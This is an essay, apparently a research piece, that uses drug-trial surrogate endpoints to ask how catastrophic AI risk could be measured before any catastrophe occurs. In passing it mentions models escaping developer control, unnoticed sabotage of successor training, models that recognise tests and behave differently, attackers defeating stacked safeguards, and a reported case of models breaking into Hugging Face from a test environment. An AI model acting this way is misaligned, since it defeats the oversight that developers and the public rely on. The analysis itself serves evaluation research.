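# Catastrophic AI risk without a hard endpoint: what could stand in for the outcome that drug trials eventually measure

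## How drug approval checks its proxies against deaths

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an AI system contributes materially to mass death or comparable damage. The system might help someone carry out an attack, or act against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop. The companies that build the most capable systems use tests to try to judge this risk before they release a model, because the outcome has not happened and nobody can wait for it.

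Drug regulators often approve a drug because it changes a laboratory measurement, without knowing whether the people who take it will live longer. Researchers can then follow those people and count how many die. AI developers have something like the laboratory measurement. Whether anything could serve as their count of deaths depends on how the medical follow-up works and what it requires.

### Endpoints, hard and surrogate

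An endpoint is a precisely defined variable that researchers compare between groups of patients in a clinical trial. Ideally it captures clinical benefit, meaning an effect on how a person feels, functions or survives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses drugs, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set out the standard terms in their Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016).

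"Hard endpoint" is not among those terms, and people use it loosely. EUPATI's *Hard Endpoint*, an entry in a European glossary for patients, covers anything well defined and objectively measurable, which includes tumour shrinkage. Heart specialists tend to use the term more strictly. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, contrast hard endpoints with surrogates. In this stricter sense, a hard endpoint is an outcome that matters in itself and that doctors can record with little room for judgement. Death is the usual example, though someone still has to decide what the patient died of. *A Novel Clinical and Stress Cardiac Magnetic Resonance (C-CMR-10) Score* defends counting deaths from any cause for that reason.

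A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers expect to predict a treatment's benefit, although it does not measure the benefit itself. For example, lowering blood pressure is worthwhile because it leads to fewer strokes, heart attacks and deaths. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) classifies blood pressure as validated, meaning that a clear mechanism and strong clinical data both support the prediction. A company that uses a validated surrogate does not later have to demonstrate the benefit directly.

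Many surrogates have a good rationale but too little clinical data, and the FDA calls these "reasonably likely". *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022) gives an example from tuberculosis, where the surrogate is the point at which a patient's sputum stops growing the bacterium. A surrogate still under evaluation is a "candidate" and cannot support an approval.

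An intermediate clinical endpoint, unlike all of these, is a real effect on the patient. It falls short of death or irreversible harm, and doctors can measure it earlier. The FDA once approved a treatment for preterm labour because it delayed delivery. The larger hope was for healthier children, and the company then had to study how the children fared.

The FDA often relies on surrogate endpoints. It approved 45% of new drugs on one between 2010 and 2012, and Agyeman and colleagues count more than 100 combinations of disease and patient group in which it uses one.

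### Approval first, confirmation afterwards

The FDA introduced its accelerated approval pathway in 1992 for drugs that treat serious conditions and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company first runs well-controlled trials that show an effect on a surrogate or an intermediate clinical endpoint. FDA staff then judge whether an effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), they may base that judgement on epidemiology, expert understanding of the disease, experience with treatment, or other evidence.

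If the answer is yes, the company may sell the drug on condition that it keeps studying it in a confirmatory trial, which checks whether the benefit is real. The parallel rule for biological products, reproduced in FindLaw's *Approval based on a surrogate endpoint*, requires this later trial to be well controlled too, and the company must pursue it with due diligence. If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA converts the approval into a regular one. The agency can withdraw the approval if the trial does not confirm the benefit or if the company neglects the trial, as FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) explains.

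*November FDA Approvals Bring New Options Across 5 Cancers* (McCormick, 2026) reports that the FDA gave accelerated approval to an injectable form of the cancer drug amivantamab for head and neck cancers that had come back or spread after earlier treatment. The approval was based on a response rate of 42%, roughly the share of patients whose tumours shrank by a set amount. A second trial, already running, has to show whether the shrinkage benefits patients.

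Improvement on a proxy often does not lead to longer survival, or nobody finds out for years whether it does. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. It estimates that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older adults, received the drugs during early access. About 80% of them took a drug for a use that the FDA later converted to regular approval, and 17%, roughly 30,000 people, for a use that was later withdrawn from the market. Only 45% took a drug for a use in which trials showed that patients lived longer.

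Withdrawal is also slow. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* covers 23 withdrawn US approvals that had rested on trials without a comparison group. These approvals lasted five years on average and ten at most. One had been based on a trial with a 66% response rate.

Naci and colleagues cite earlier work in which more than half of accelerated approvals relied on a surrogate again in the trial meant to verify the benefit. So "verified" in the FDA's sense does not always mean that anybody compared deaths. Outsiders can still count these failures, because patients' survival is recorded and can be checked later.

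Congress has since tightened the pathway with a 2023 mandate that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, according to Clinical Leader (2026), a trade publication. In draft guidance, the FDA went further and said it would not consider accelerated approval where an adequate trial of clinical benefit is not feasible, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. (Drugs that cannot ethically be tested on humans go through a separate rule, which relies on animal studies.) On this view, a regulator may accept a weak proxy mainly because a stronger check will follow, and has much less reason to accept one where no such check is possible.

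### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known case of a surrogate failing its check predates accelerated approval. Many people who survive a heart attack later have premature beats from the lower chambers of the heart. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (DeMets and Friedman) puts the death rate associated with an increase in these beats at about four times the normal rate. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats very well. The FDA had approved both drugs for serious rhythm disorders, and doctors prescribed them increasingly widely during the 1980s, believing that a steadier heartbeat meant a lower risk of sudden death. Earlier trials of such drugs had not shown that they saved lives. By 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other, according to the manufacturers' estimate in Maloney (1989), *Consequences of the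 Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a government body, paid for a test of the belief, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Enrolment began in June 1987. The patients had survived a heart attack and had extra heartbeats that caused few or no symptoms. Each patient first took the trial drugs openly until doctors found one that removed at least 80% of the extra beats. Only patients who responded this well entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo. The drugs had therefore already improved the proxy in every patient whose survival the investigators compared.

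The investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients, with death from a disturbed heart rhythm as the main endpoint and death from any cause as a secondary one. They designed their statistical analysis to detect a benefit. An independent board that monitored the data also asked for a warning threshold for harm, though its members did not expect to need it.

In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with the groups labelled only X and Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. These were about 5% of the deaths the investigators expected over the whole trial, and the board chose to stay blind and meet again in six months. The gap had widened by March 1989, when the members learned which group was which and asked staff to check the treatment codes and search the clinics for unreported deaths. With late reports included, the September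 figures would have been 10 and 22. In April, when only 15% of the planned events had been recorded, the board recommended stopping both drugs.

The investigators published the figures that August in their *Preliminary report* (1989), after following patients for an average of 10 months. DeMets and Friedman give the final count, which includes a few patients whom doctors revived after their hearts stopped.

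| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| **Preliminary report: patients** | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| **Final count: patients** | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths and revived cardiac arrests | 63 | 26 |
| – from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| – from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| – from causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |

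In the preliminary figures, patients on the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of patients on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The excess was entirely in deaths and cardiac arrests from heart causes, as one would expect if the drugs were the cause.

A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial because it worked differently and few patients had yet taken it. This time the investigators used a placebo from the first day. Within the first two weeks of treatment, 17 patients on moricizine died suddenly, compared with 3 on placebo, and the board ended that part of the trial in July 1991.

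The extra beats did identify people in danger, but removing the beats did not remove the danger, and the drugs had other effects on the heart. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) describe a likely mechanism in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. Flecainide slows the heart's electrical signal, and in heart muscle that is short of blood, a slowed signal can circle back and set off a lethal rhythm. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group cites the case as evidence that a marker can track an outcome from patient to patient and still fail to predict how a treatment will affect that outcome.

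### What the correction needed

CAST could overturn a settled medical belief in under two years because it counted deaths, which were common in these patients. About 3 in 100 died within ten months even on placebo, so fewer than 1,500 people were enough to expose the harm. The deaths also came soon, while doctors were still prescribing the drugs and could stop. Attributing a death to arrhythmia takes judgement, but total deaths were also higher on the drugs, which left little to argue about.

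Random assignment helped reveal that the drugs were causing deaths. When someone who has recently had a heart attack dies suddenly, the heart attack is the obvious explanation, so a doctor looking at a single case could not have attributed the death to the drug. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, point out that the drug companies' existing data on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of the problem. They also found that the placebo group had an unusually low rate of death from arrhythmia, so comparing the treated patients with past records instead would probably have made the drugs look less dangerous than they were.

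Even a good trial's result may not apply to patients unlike those it studied. Karakasis and colleagues accept the result for people with a recent heart attack and a weakened heart, but argue that doctors spent three decades applying it to kinds of heart disease the trial didn't include.

### Judging an AI model before release

An AI developer about to release a model is in roughly the same position as a drug company that has a laboratory result but no survival data. Its main evidence comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could lead to severe harm. Testers may ask the model expert questions about biology, or have it try to break into a simulated company network. Some studies measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with other tools, usually the internet. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google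 DeepMind and others also publish thresholds, which are capability levels at which they commit to adding safeguards. These safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, running separate programs that screen requests and answers, banning abusive accounts, and protecting the model from theft. Developers hire people to try to defeat the safeguards, then decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

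AI capability tests predict harm, as do some of the surrogates drug regulators use, such as a change in the heart's electrical trace that warns of a dangerous rhythm, though most drug surrogates predict benefit. In the FDA's terms, a model's score on a capability test is at best a "reasonably likely" surrogate for its contribution to a catastrophe, and many such tests would be only candidate surrogates. Releasing a model after these tests resembles an accelerated approval, except that no developer has a later trial under way to count the catastrophes. What could take the place of that confirmatory trial?

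## Why catastrophe cannot serve as the endpoint: rarity, delay and unrepeatability

A confirmatory trial needs an outcome that investigators have defined in advance and can recognise when it occurs. In the heart-rhythm trial, that outcome was death. Lawmakers and AI developers have defined catastrophic harm in several ways, and their definitions differ on whether anyone has to die and, if so, how many people.

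### What would be counted

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has the most exact definition. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most powerful models will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. It must also take one of three forms:

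- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The law leaves out risks from information that people could find publicly, in much the same form, without an AI model.

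The number 50 was a drafting choice. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill gives the threshold as more than 100 people, and the analysis of the amended bill gives it as more than 50. The law's duties are now in effect, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) still listed the law as current in mid-November, although a US Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026).

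The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has no such number. Companies sign it voluntarily, as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* lists four risks signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It describes the harm it covers by features such as speed, chain reactions and permanence. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the underlying rules for model providers on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

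OpenAI sets a much higher threshold than California does. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an event counts as "severe harm" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) confirms the earlier document as its foundation and explains how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules.

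Anthropic once had a similar number and dropped it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, quotes the company's first policy, which referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage "directly caused by an AI model". Kasirzadeh objected that nobody had justified the figures, and that a company could argue for a higher death-toll threshold to keep its system in a lower risk class. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning. Its examples are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and the company deals with statutory thresholds in separate documents.

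An incident that killed 200 people could therefore count as a catastrophe under California's definition but fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A low threshold gives investigators more events to count, but smaller events are weaker evidence about the risk of very large ones.

### Three cases

Suppose a small group kills several hundred people in an attack it planned with a model's help. The deaths would be obvious, though if the group had released a pathogen, doctors might at first mistake the attack for a natural outbreak. It would be harder to determine when the group used the model, since it might have done so a year earlier and perhaps consulted several other models too.

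Attribution would be harder still. Under SB 53, investigators would have to decide whether the model gave expert-level help and whether the same information was publicly available. They would need the group's conversations with the model, but the attackers may have deleted them, and if they ran a model on their own computers, no developer ever had a copy. Even a complete transcript would not show how far the attackers would have got with a search engine instead. Doctors looking at a single sudden death in the heart trial had the same problem, which random assignment solved.

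Whether an attack counts also depends on how the definition is worded. Anthropic's first policy covered only devastation that "wouldn't have occurred without" the model. If the model only saved the attackers six months, the policy would not cover the attack, yet a court could easily find that the model had "materially contributed" to it.

If a cyberattack shut down a power grid or a hospital network, engineers would notice the outage at once but might mistake it for an equipment fault, and the intruders could have been inside the network for months. The definitions also differ widely on such attacks. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that people directed step by step, with the model writing the code, would seem to fall outside that part of the law however many people it killed. The EU code also covers attacks that a model enabled.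 The financial totals would differ too, because California counts property damage and OpenAI counts economic damage, which could include weeks of lost business.

The public may learn that a model was involved only if the developer says so. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, from outside the test environment. 高 (2026) adds in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that the EU found out from a company blog post, according to a complaint by Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act. The break-in was not a catastrophe, but an outsider who saw only the intrusion would have had little reason to suspect a model acting by itself.

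Loss of control is the hardest of the three cases because it may not be a recognizable event. The European Commission defines the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under SB 53, evading control is catastrophic only if it contributes to the deaths or damage in the law's definition. Anthropic is concerned with sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, for example if a model interfered with how the company trains its successors. According to its policy, irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. Investigators could hardly date an act that nobody noticed, and its immediate effect would be a higher probability of catastrophe rather than deaths that could be counted.

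Responsibility may also be spread across several systems. Kasirzadeh notes that several models, each safe enough alone, could together cause a disaster, and that an AI system could contribute indirectly, such as by setting off an arms race between states. Relevant information may also be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time companies become aware of a serious incident, which the European Commission gives as a reason for them to keep records beforehand.

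A catastrophic outcome is only partly a hard endpoint, because investigators can count deaths with little judgement but need a great deal of it to decide what a model contributed.

### Four separate obstacles

Even with a perfect definition of catastrophe, investigators could not run a trial that used it as the endpoint. Several difficulties prevent this, and they call for different remedies, though people often group them under the accurate observation that catastrophes are rare.

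Rarity leaves too few events to compare, a problem the heart trial did not have. Investigators can enlarge the sample by pooling records from many developers, lowering the threshold for what counts, or waiting longer.

The longer investigators wait for a catastrophe, the more likely the result is to come too late for the models in use. When the EU code came out in July 2025, its chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the European market. All three companies have since released stronger ones. If an attacker spends two years preparing with a model, its developer will have moved on to another by the time the result is known. Drug trials can be slow too, but a drug is the same molecule after five years, so a late result still applies to what doctors are prescribing. A late result about an AI model is useful only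 to the extent that its successors resemble it or copies of it are still in circulation, as they will be if the developer published it for anyone to download. Investigators therefore need an earlier outcome, some step on the way to the catastrophe that they can observe while the model is still in use.

In a drug trial, one patient's death leaves the other patients' risk much as it was, so investigators can add the deaths up. Catastrophes can't be added up this way. Extinction would leave nobody to record another outcome. A lesser disaster would leave people alive to study it, but it would also change the risk they wanted to measure. Governments would pass emergency laws, developers would withdraw models or rebuild their safeguards, and other attackers might copy the method, so the next year would be a poor guide to the years before it. Collecting more catastrophes would not solve this problem.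 The evidence has to come from smaller events or from parts of the process that people can repeat safely.

The last obstacle is ethical and would remain even if catastrophes were common, quick and repeatable. Researchers must not give a dangerous model to a random half of a group of would-be attackers and count the victims. The heart trial's investigators could randomly assign patients because they believed the drugs would help, whereas a trial of AI-assisted attacks would have harm as its purpose. Researchers can still compare people randomly assigned to work with or without a model if the task stops well short of harm, but such a trial would not measure the catastrophic outcome itself.

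These remedies interfere with one another. Pooling many years of records helps with rarity, but it mixes today's models with much weaker ones. Measuring an earlier outcome avoids the delay and some of the ethical problem, but it again raises the question of whether the earlier outcome predicts the later one.

### What a clean record can exclude

We can calculate how much reassurance to take from the absence of a catastrophe so far. The standard result dates from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand (cited in Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*).

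Let p be the probability of the outcome in a single trial. If the trials are independent and p stays the same, the probability of getting through n trials without the outcome is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, treating p as incompatible if it would give the clean record less than a 5% chance. That value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

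p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on an event's probability is about 3/n after n trials without the event. The approximation is poor for small n, so one should then use the exact bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean years | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper bound on annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 53% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
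| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Chatbots built on large language models have been in wide public use for about four years. If none of those years contained a catastrophic outcome, that record alone rules out, at 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above about 53%. The true risk could be far lower, but four years is too short a record to distinguish a tiny risk from a very large one. Even if the probability were 20% a year, there would be a 41% chance of four years without a catastrophe. Lowering the upper bound to 1% a year would take about 300 years without one.

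Counting conversations instead of years adds no information about the annual risk, even though there have been billions of conversations. Suppose there are N conversations a year for T years, all without catastrophe. The bound is then 3/(NT) per conversation, which is very small. But people go on having N conversations every year, so the bound on the expected number of catastrophes per year is N × 3/(NT), or 3/T, which doesn't depend on N. With T = 4, the bound is about 0.75 expected catastrophes a year, which corresponds to a 53% chance of at least one.

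The calculation also makes the record look more reassuring than it is, because it assumes that the probability of catastrophe stays the same from year to year. The absence of a catastrophe in 2023 is evidence about the models of 2023, which could do far less than the models of 2026. If risk rises with capability, the early years provide very little evidence about the risk in the next year.

### What a clean test can exclude

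Developers can test a model thousands of times in an afternoon, so they don't have to rely on waiting for a catastrophe. In red-teaming, testers try to get harmful output from a model, and a report that they got none often serves as evidence of safety. Kaur works out how strong that evidence is.

The method compares the hypothesis that the model produces harmful output at some elevated rate, p, with the hypothesis that the rate is acceptable, which Kaur usually takes to mean p/2. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither hypothesis. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more the result favours the acceptable rate.

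Take 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public test called AdvBench, and harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005. If all 520 prompts come back clean, the ratio is

(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77.

Someone who began at 50% for the more dangerous hypothesis would move to about 44%. That is a small shift for a result that might appear in a safety report as "no harmful outputs observed". A single harmful output among the 520 would have a likelihood ratio of 1.54 and would instead raise the probability from 50% to about 61%.

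Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds on a fixed testing budget. For a clean test, this ceiling depends on how common the harm is. The table shows how many clean prompts are needed to shift the odds towards safety by different factors, when a given rate of harm is compared with one half as high.

| Elevated harm rate | To halve the odds of danger | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
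|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How far the odds should move depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the number of prompts in the right-hand column. Existing tests have enough for a harm that appears once in 100 attempts. But the largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, well short of what every other row requires.

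Kaur then reverses the calculation to find the lowest harm rate at which a passive test is useful. If nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, and a clean result has to at least halve the odds of danger, the harm rate must be above roughly 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, no passive test of feasible size is good enough, however varied the prompts. Nobody has good measurements of how often models help with biological or chemical weapons, so Kaur does not claim that those rates fall below the threshold. If they do, Kaur argues, developers should stop building larger passive tests for these harms and find other evidence.

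Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Test designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest. With 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The prompts may also differ from what users type. Kaur compared two public tests with about 9,000 real queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries were ordinary ones, though, and the test prompts might be more similar to real attacks. No large public collection of real attacks exists to check this against.

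Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. For example, a campaign in which experts adapt each attempt to the last might succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign would then provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. These success rates are Kaur's illustrations, and developers would need a reference model they know is dangerous to measure the 90% rate. The advantage shrinks if the model under test recognises the test and behaves differently.

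This is the most useful part of Kaur's argument for anyone designing evaluations, because it shows that improving a test's ability to tell safe models from dangerous ones helps far more than increasing the volume of testing. But the event in all these calculations is a harmful output. To cause a catastrophe, somebody who gets one would still have to act on it, succeed, and kill a great many people, and a test of outputs cannot measure how often that would happen.

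### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before large language models. The usual target for the most critical systems on a passenger aircraft is at most about a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, argued that testing could not demonstrate reliability of that order.

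By the rule of three, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without failure, or some 340,000 years, to put an upper bound of one in a billion on the hourly failure rate. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 34 years, but any change to the program would, strictly speaking, mean starting the test again.

Butler and Finelli argued that redundancy does not let engineers avoid the long tests needed to show that failures are extremely rare. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, a rate engineers can verify by testing. If they fail independently, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But the independence is an assumption. Separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem, and experiments had found their programs failing together more often than chance would predict. To show that joint failures are as rare as the calculation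 implies, engineers would have to run those long tests on the joint system.

AI developers face a version of this whenever they stack safeguards. If a model's own training stops 99% of dangerous requests and a separate filter also stops 99%, only 1 in 10,000 gets through, provided the two fail independently. But an attacker looks for phrasing that defeats both, and once they find it, the combined figure is a poor guide to how many of their requests will get through.

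Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean record should lead one to believe. Start from something close to complete ignorance about the failure rate, and suppose the system has run for a time t without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time s works out as

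t / (t + s).

When s equals t, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. Anyone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must have nearly all of that confidence before the test, from other evidence such as the quality of the design or a mathematical proof. If we apply this to AI and generously assume that nothing has changed, four years without catastrophe would give an even chance of four more.

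That figure shouldn't be read as a forecast, because hardly anyone is completely ignorant about the risk. Other knowledge, such as how hard the attacks are or how few people want to carry them out, may justify far more confidence or far less. Littlewood and Strigini show that the confidence has to come from that other knowledge, because the clean record contributes so little.

The aircraft engineers had an easier task in one respect. Their software stayed the same while they tested it, and they could describe the conditions of a flight fairly well. The conditions in which an AI model is used are harder to describe, because some people search for inputs that nobody tested.

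### What survivors can learn from their own survival

A further worry about extinction is that a clean record may not be evidence at all, because nobody could ever look back on a history that contained human extinction. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines the consequences for natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

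Suppose that a certain kind of disaster had probability P of happening in some past period, and that it would have wiped out our ancestors with probability Q. Some possible histories contain no disaster, with probability 1 − P. In others the disaster happened and our ancestors came through, with probability P(1 − Q). Observers exist only in these two groups. Among them, the share with a disaster in their past is

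P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ).

If P is 10% and Q is 90%, the share is about 1.1%, so survivors who took their own history as a fair sample would think the disaster about nine times rarer than it is. As Q approaches 100%, the share falls to zero, so the most lethal disasters would leave no trace in survivors' records. This gap is called the anthropic shadow.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that, although we could not discover such an event in our own past, this does not bias our estimates in the way that studying only successful companies biases an estimate of how often companies fail.

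What survivors can learn from a record without disasters depends on whether they treat their own survival as evidence or take it as given. If they treat it as evidence, they can reason from the record in the ordinary way, because their survival was not guaranteed and they would probably not exist in a dangerous world. The probability that a period passes with no disaster and people alive at the end of it is 1 − P, the same figure an outside observer would use. If they take their survival as given, a disaster that always kills everyone is certain to be missing from their record, whatever its probability, so they learn nothing from its absence. The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad supports treating survival as evidence. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired could not have observed anything else, but would still be right to suspect that they meant to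 miss.

I find no need to settle the harder version of the question here.

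## Can a proxy be validated when the outcome has never been seen?

If AI developers could validate a capability test as a proxy, as medical researchers have done with blood pressure, they would need a confirmatory trial much less. Medical statisticians have worked on validating proxies since the late 1980s, and their main methods all require data on the outcome itself.

### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice gave the first formal definition in 1989, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, set out with its symbols. Prentice wanted a trial that tests whether a treatment changes the surrogate to be a valid test of whether it changes the outcome too. Write Z for the treatment a patient receives, S for the surrogate, and λ(t) for the rate at which patients who have so far escaped the outcome suffer it at time t. The main requirement is

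λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S).

In words, once we know a patient's surrogate value, we learn nothing more about the risk from knowing which treatment the patient took. The surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Prentice also required that the surrogate predict the outcome, so that λ(t | S) differs from λ(t), and that any treatment effect on the surrogate change the average risk.

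The heart-rhythm drugs failed this test. They removed the extra beats but raised the death rate, so knowing whether a patient took flecainide helped predict the risk of death even when the patient's heartbeat record was already known.

The equation sets a standard that *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls "probably unrealistic", and no trial of finite size can show that two rates are exactly equal. Data can also satisfy the equation misleadingly. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the surrogate and the outcome may have common causes that the equation leaves out.

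### Comparing effects across trials

In 2000 Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proposed a method that compares whole trials as well as individual patients. In each trial, researchers estimate how much the treatment changed the surrogate and how much it changed the outcome. Each trial supplies one point on a graph, and statisticians fit a line through the points:

effect on outcome = a + b × (effect on surrogate) + error.

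*Using Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Methods to Incorporate Real-World Evidence* gives Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes's conditions for a perfect surrogate, based on the line relating treatment effects on the surrogate to effects on the outcome. The intercept a must be zero, so that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate has no effect on the outcome. The slope b must not be zero, and the error must be zero, so that every trial lies exactly on the line. Real surrogates fall short, and statisticians report how far with the trial-level R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for. A surrogate with a high R² has trial-level surrogacy, meaning that researchers can use a new treatment's effect on the surrogate to predict its effect on the outcome.

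A marker can predict individual patients' outcomes well and still be a poor guide to whether a drug improves those outcomes. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes an example in breast cancer patients who took drugs before surgery. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no tumour left at surgery relapsed, or suffered another serious event, at less than half the rate of the others. Yet the drugs that cleared more tumours did not reliably delay those events, and the trial-level R² was 0.03.

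The table shows that result alongside others from the same paper and one from *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues, 2026), a study of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

| Surrogate | Outcome | Trials | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tumour left at surgery, breast cancer | Survival without relapse or similar event | 12 | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.25) |
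| Survival without relapse, HER2-positive breast cancer | Overall survival | 8 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Survival without progression, advanced colorectal cancer, earlier analysis | Overall survival | 10 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
| The same, later analysis | Overall survival | 22 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |
| Almost no detectable cancer cells, myeloma | Survival without progression | 11 | 0.69 (0.28 to 0.89) |

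The colorectal surrogate was nearly perfect while patients had few options after their cancer progressed, but it weakened once doctors had more drugs to offer them. So even a good validation can stop holding when treatment changes, and Buyse and colleagues warn that it also may not apply to a drug that works in a new way.

The estimates themselves are unreliable. Ge and colleagues simulated sets of 10 to 30 trials and applied acceptance rules that a research team had used in a submission to the FDA. Even when the true R² was only 0.30, the surrogate met the rules for use in accelerated approval in at least 98% of simulations. Under the rules, a strong correlation among patients could make up for a weak one among trials, and the statistical method overestimated the correlation among patients.

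### Why a good predictor can fail

Buyse and colleagues give several reasons why a marker can predict which patients will do badly and still fail to predict a treatment's effect. Each reason has a counterpart in AI testing.

The treatment may affect the outcome in ways that don't involve the marker, as the heart-rhythm drugs did. A developer who removes biology papers from a model's training data will probably lower its biology score, but the model may still help an attacker plan, organise and recover from mistakes.

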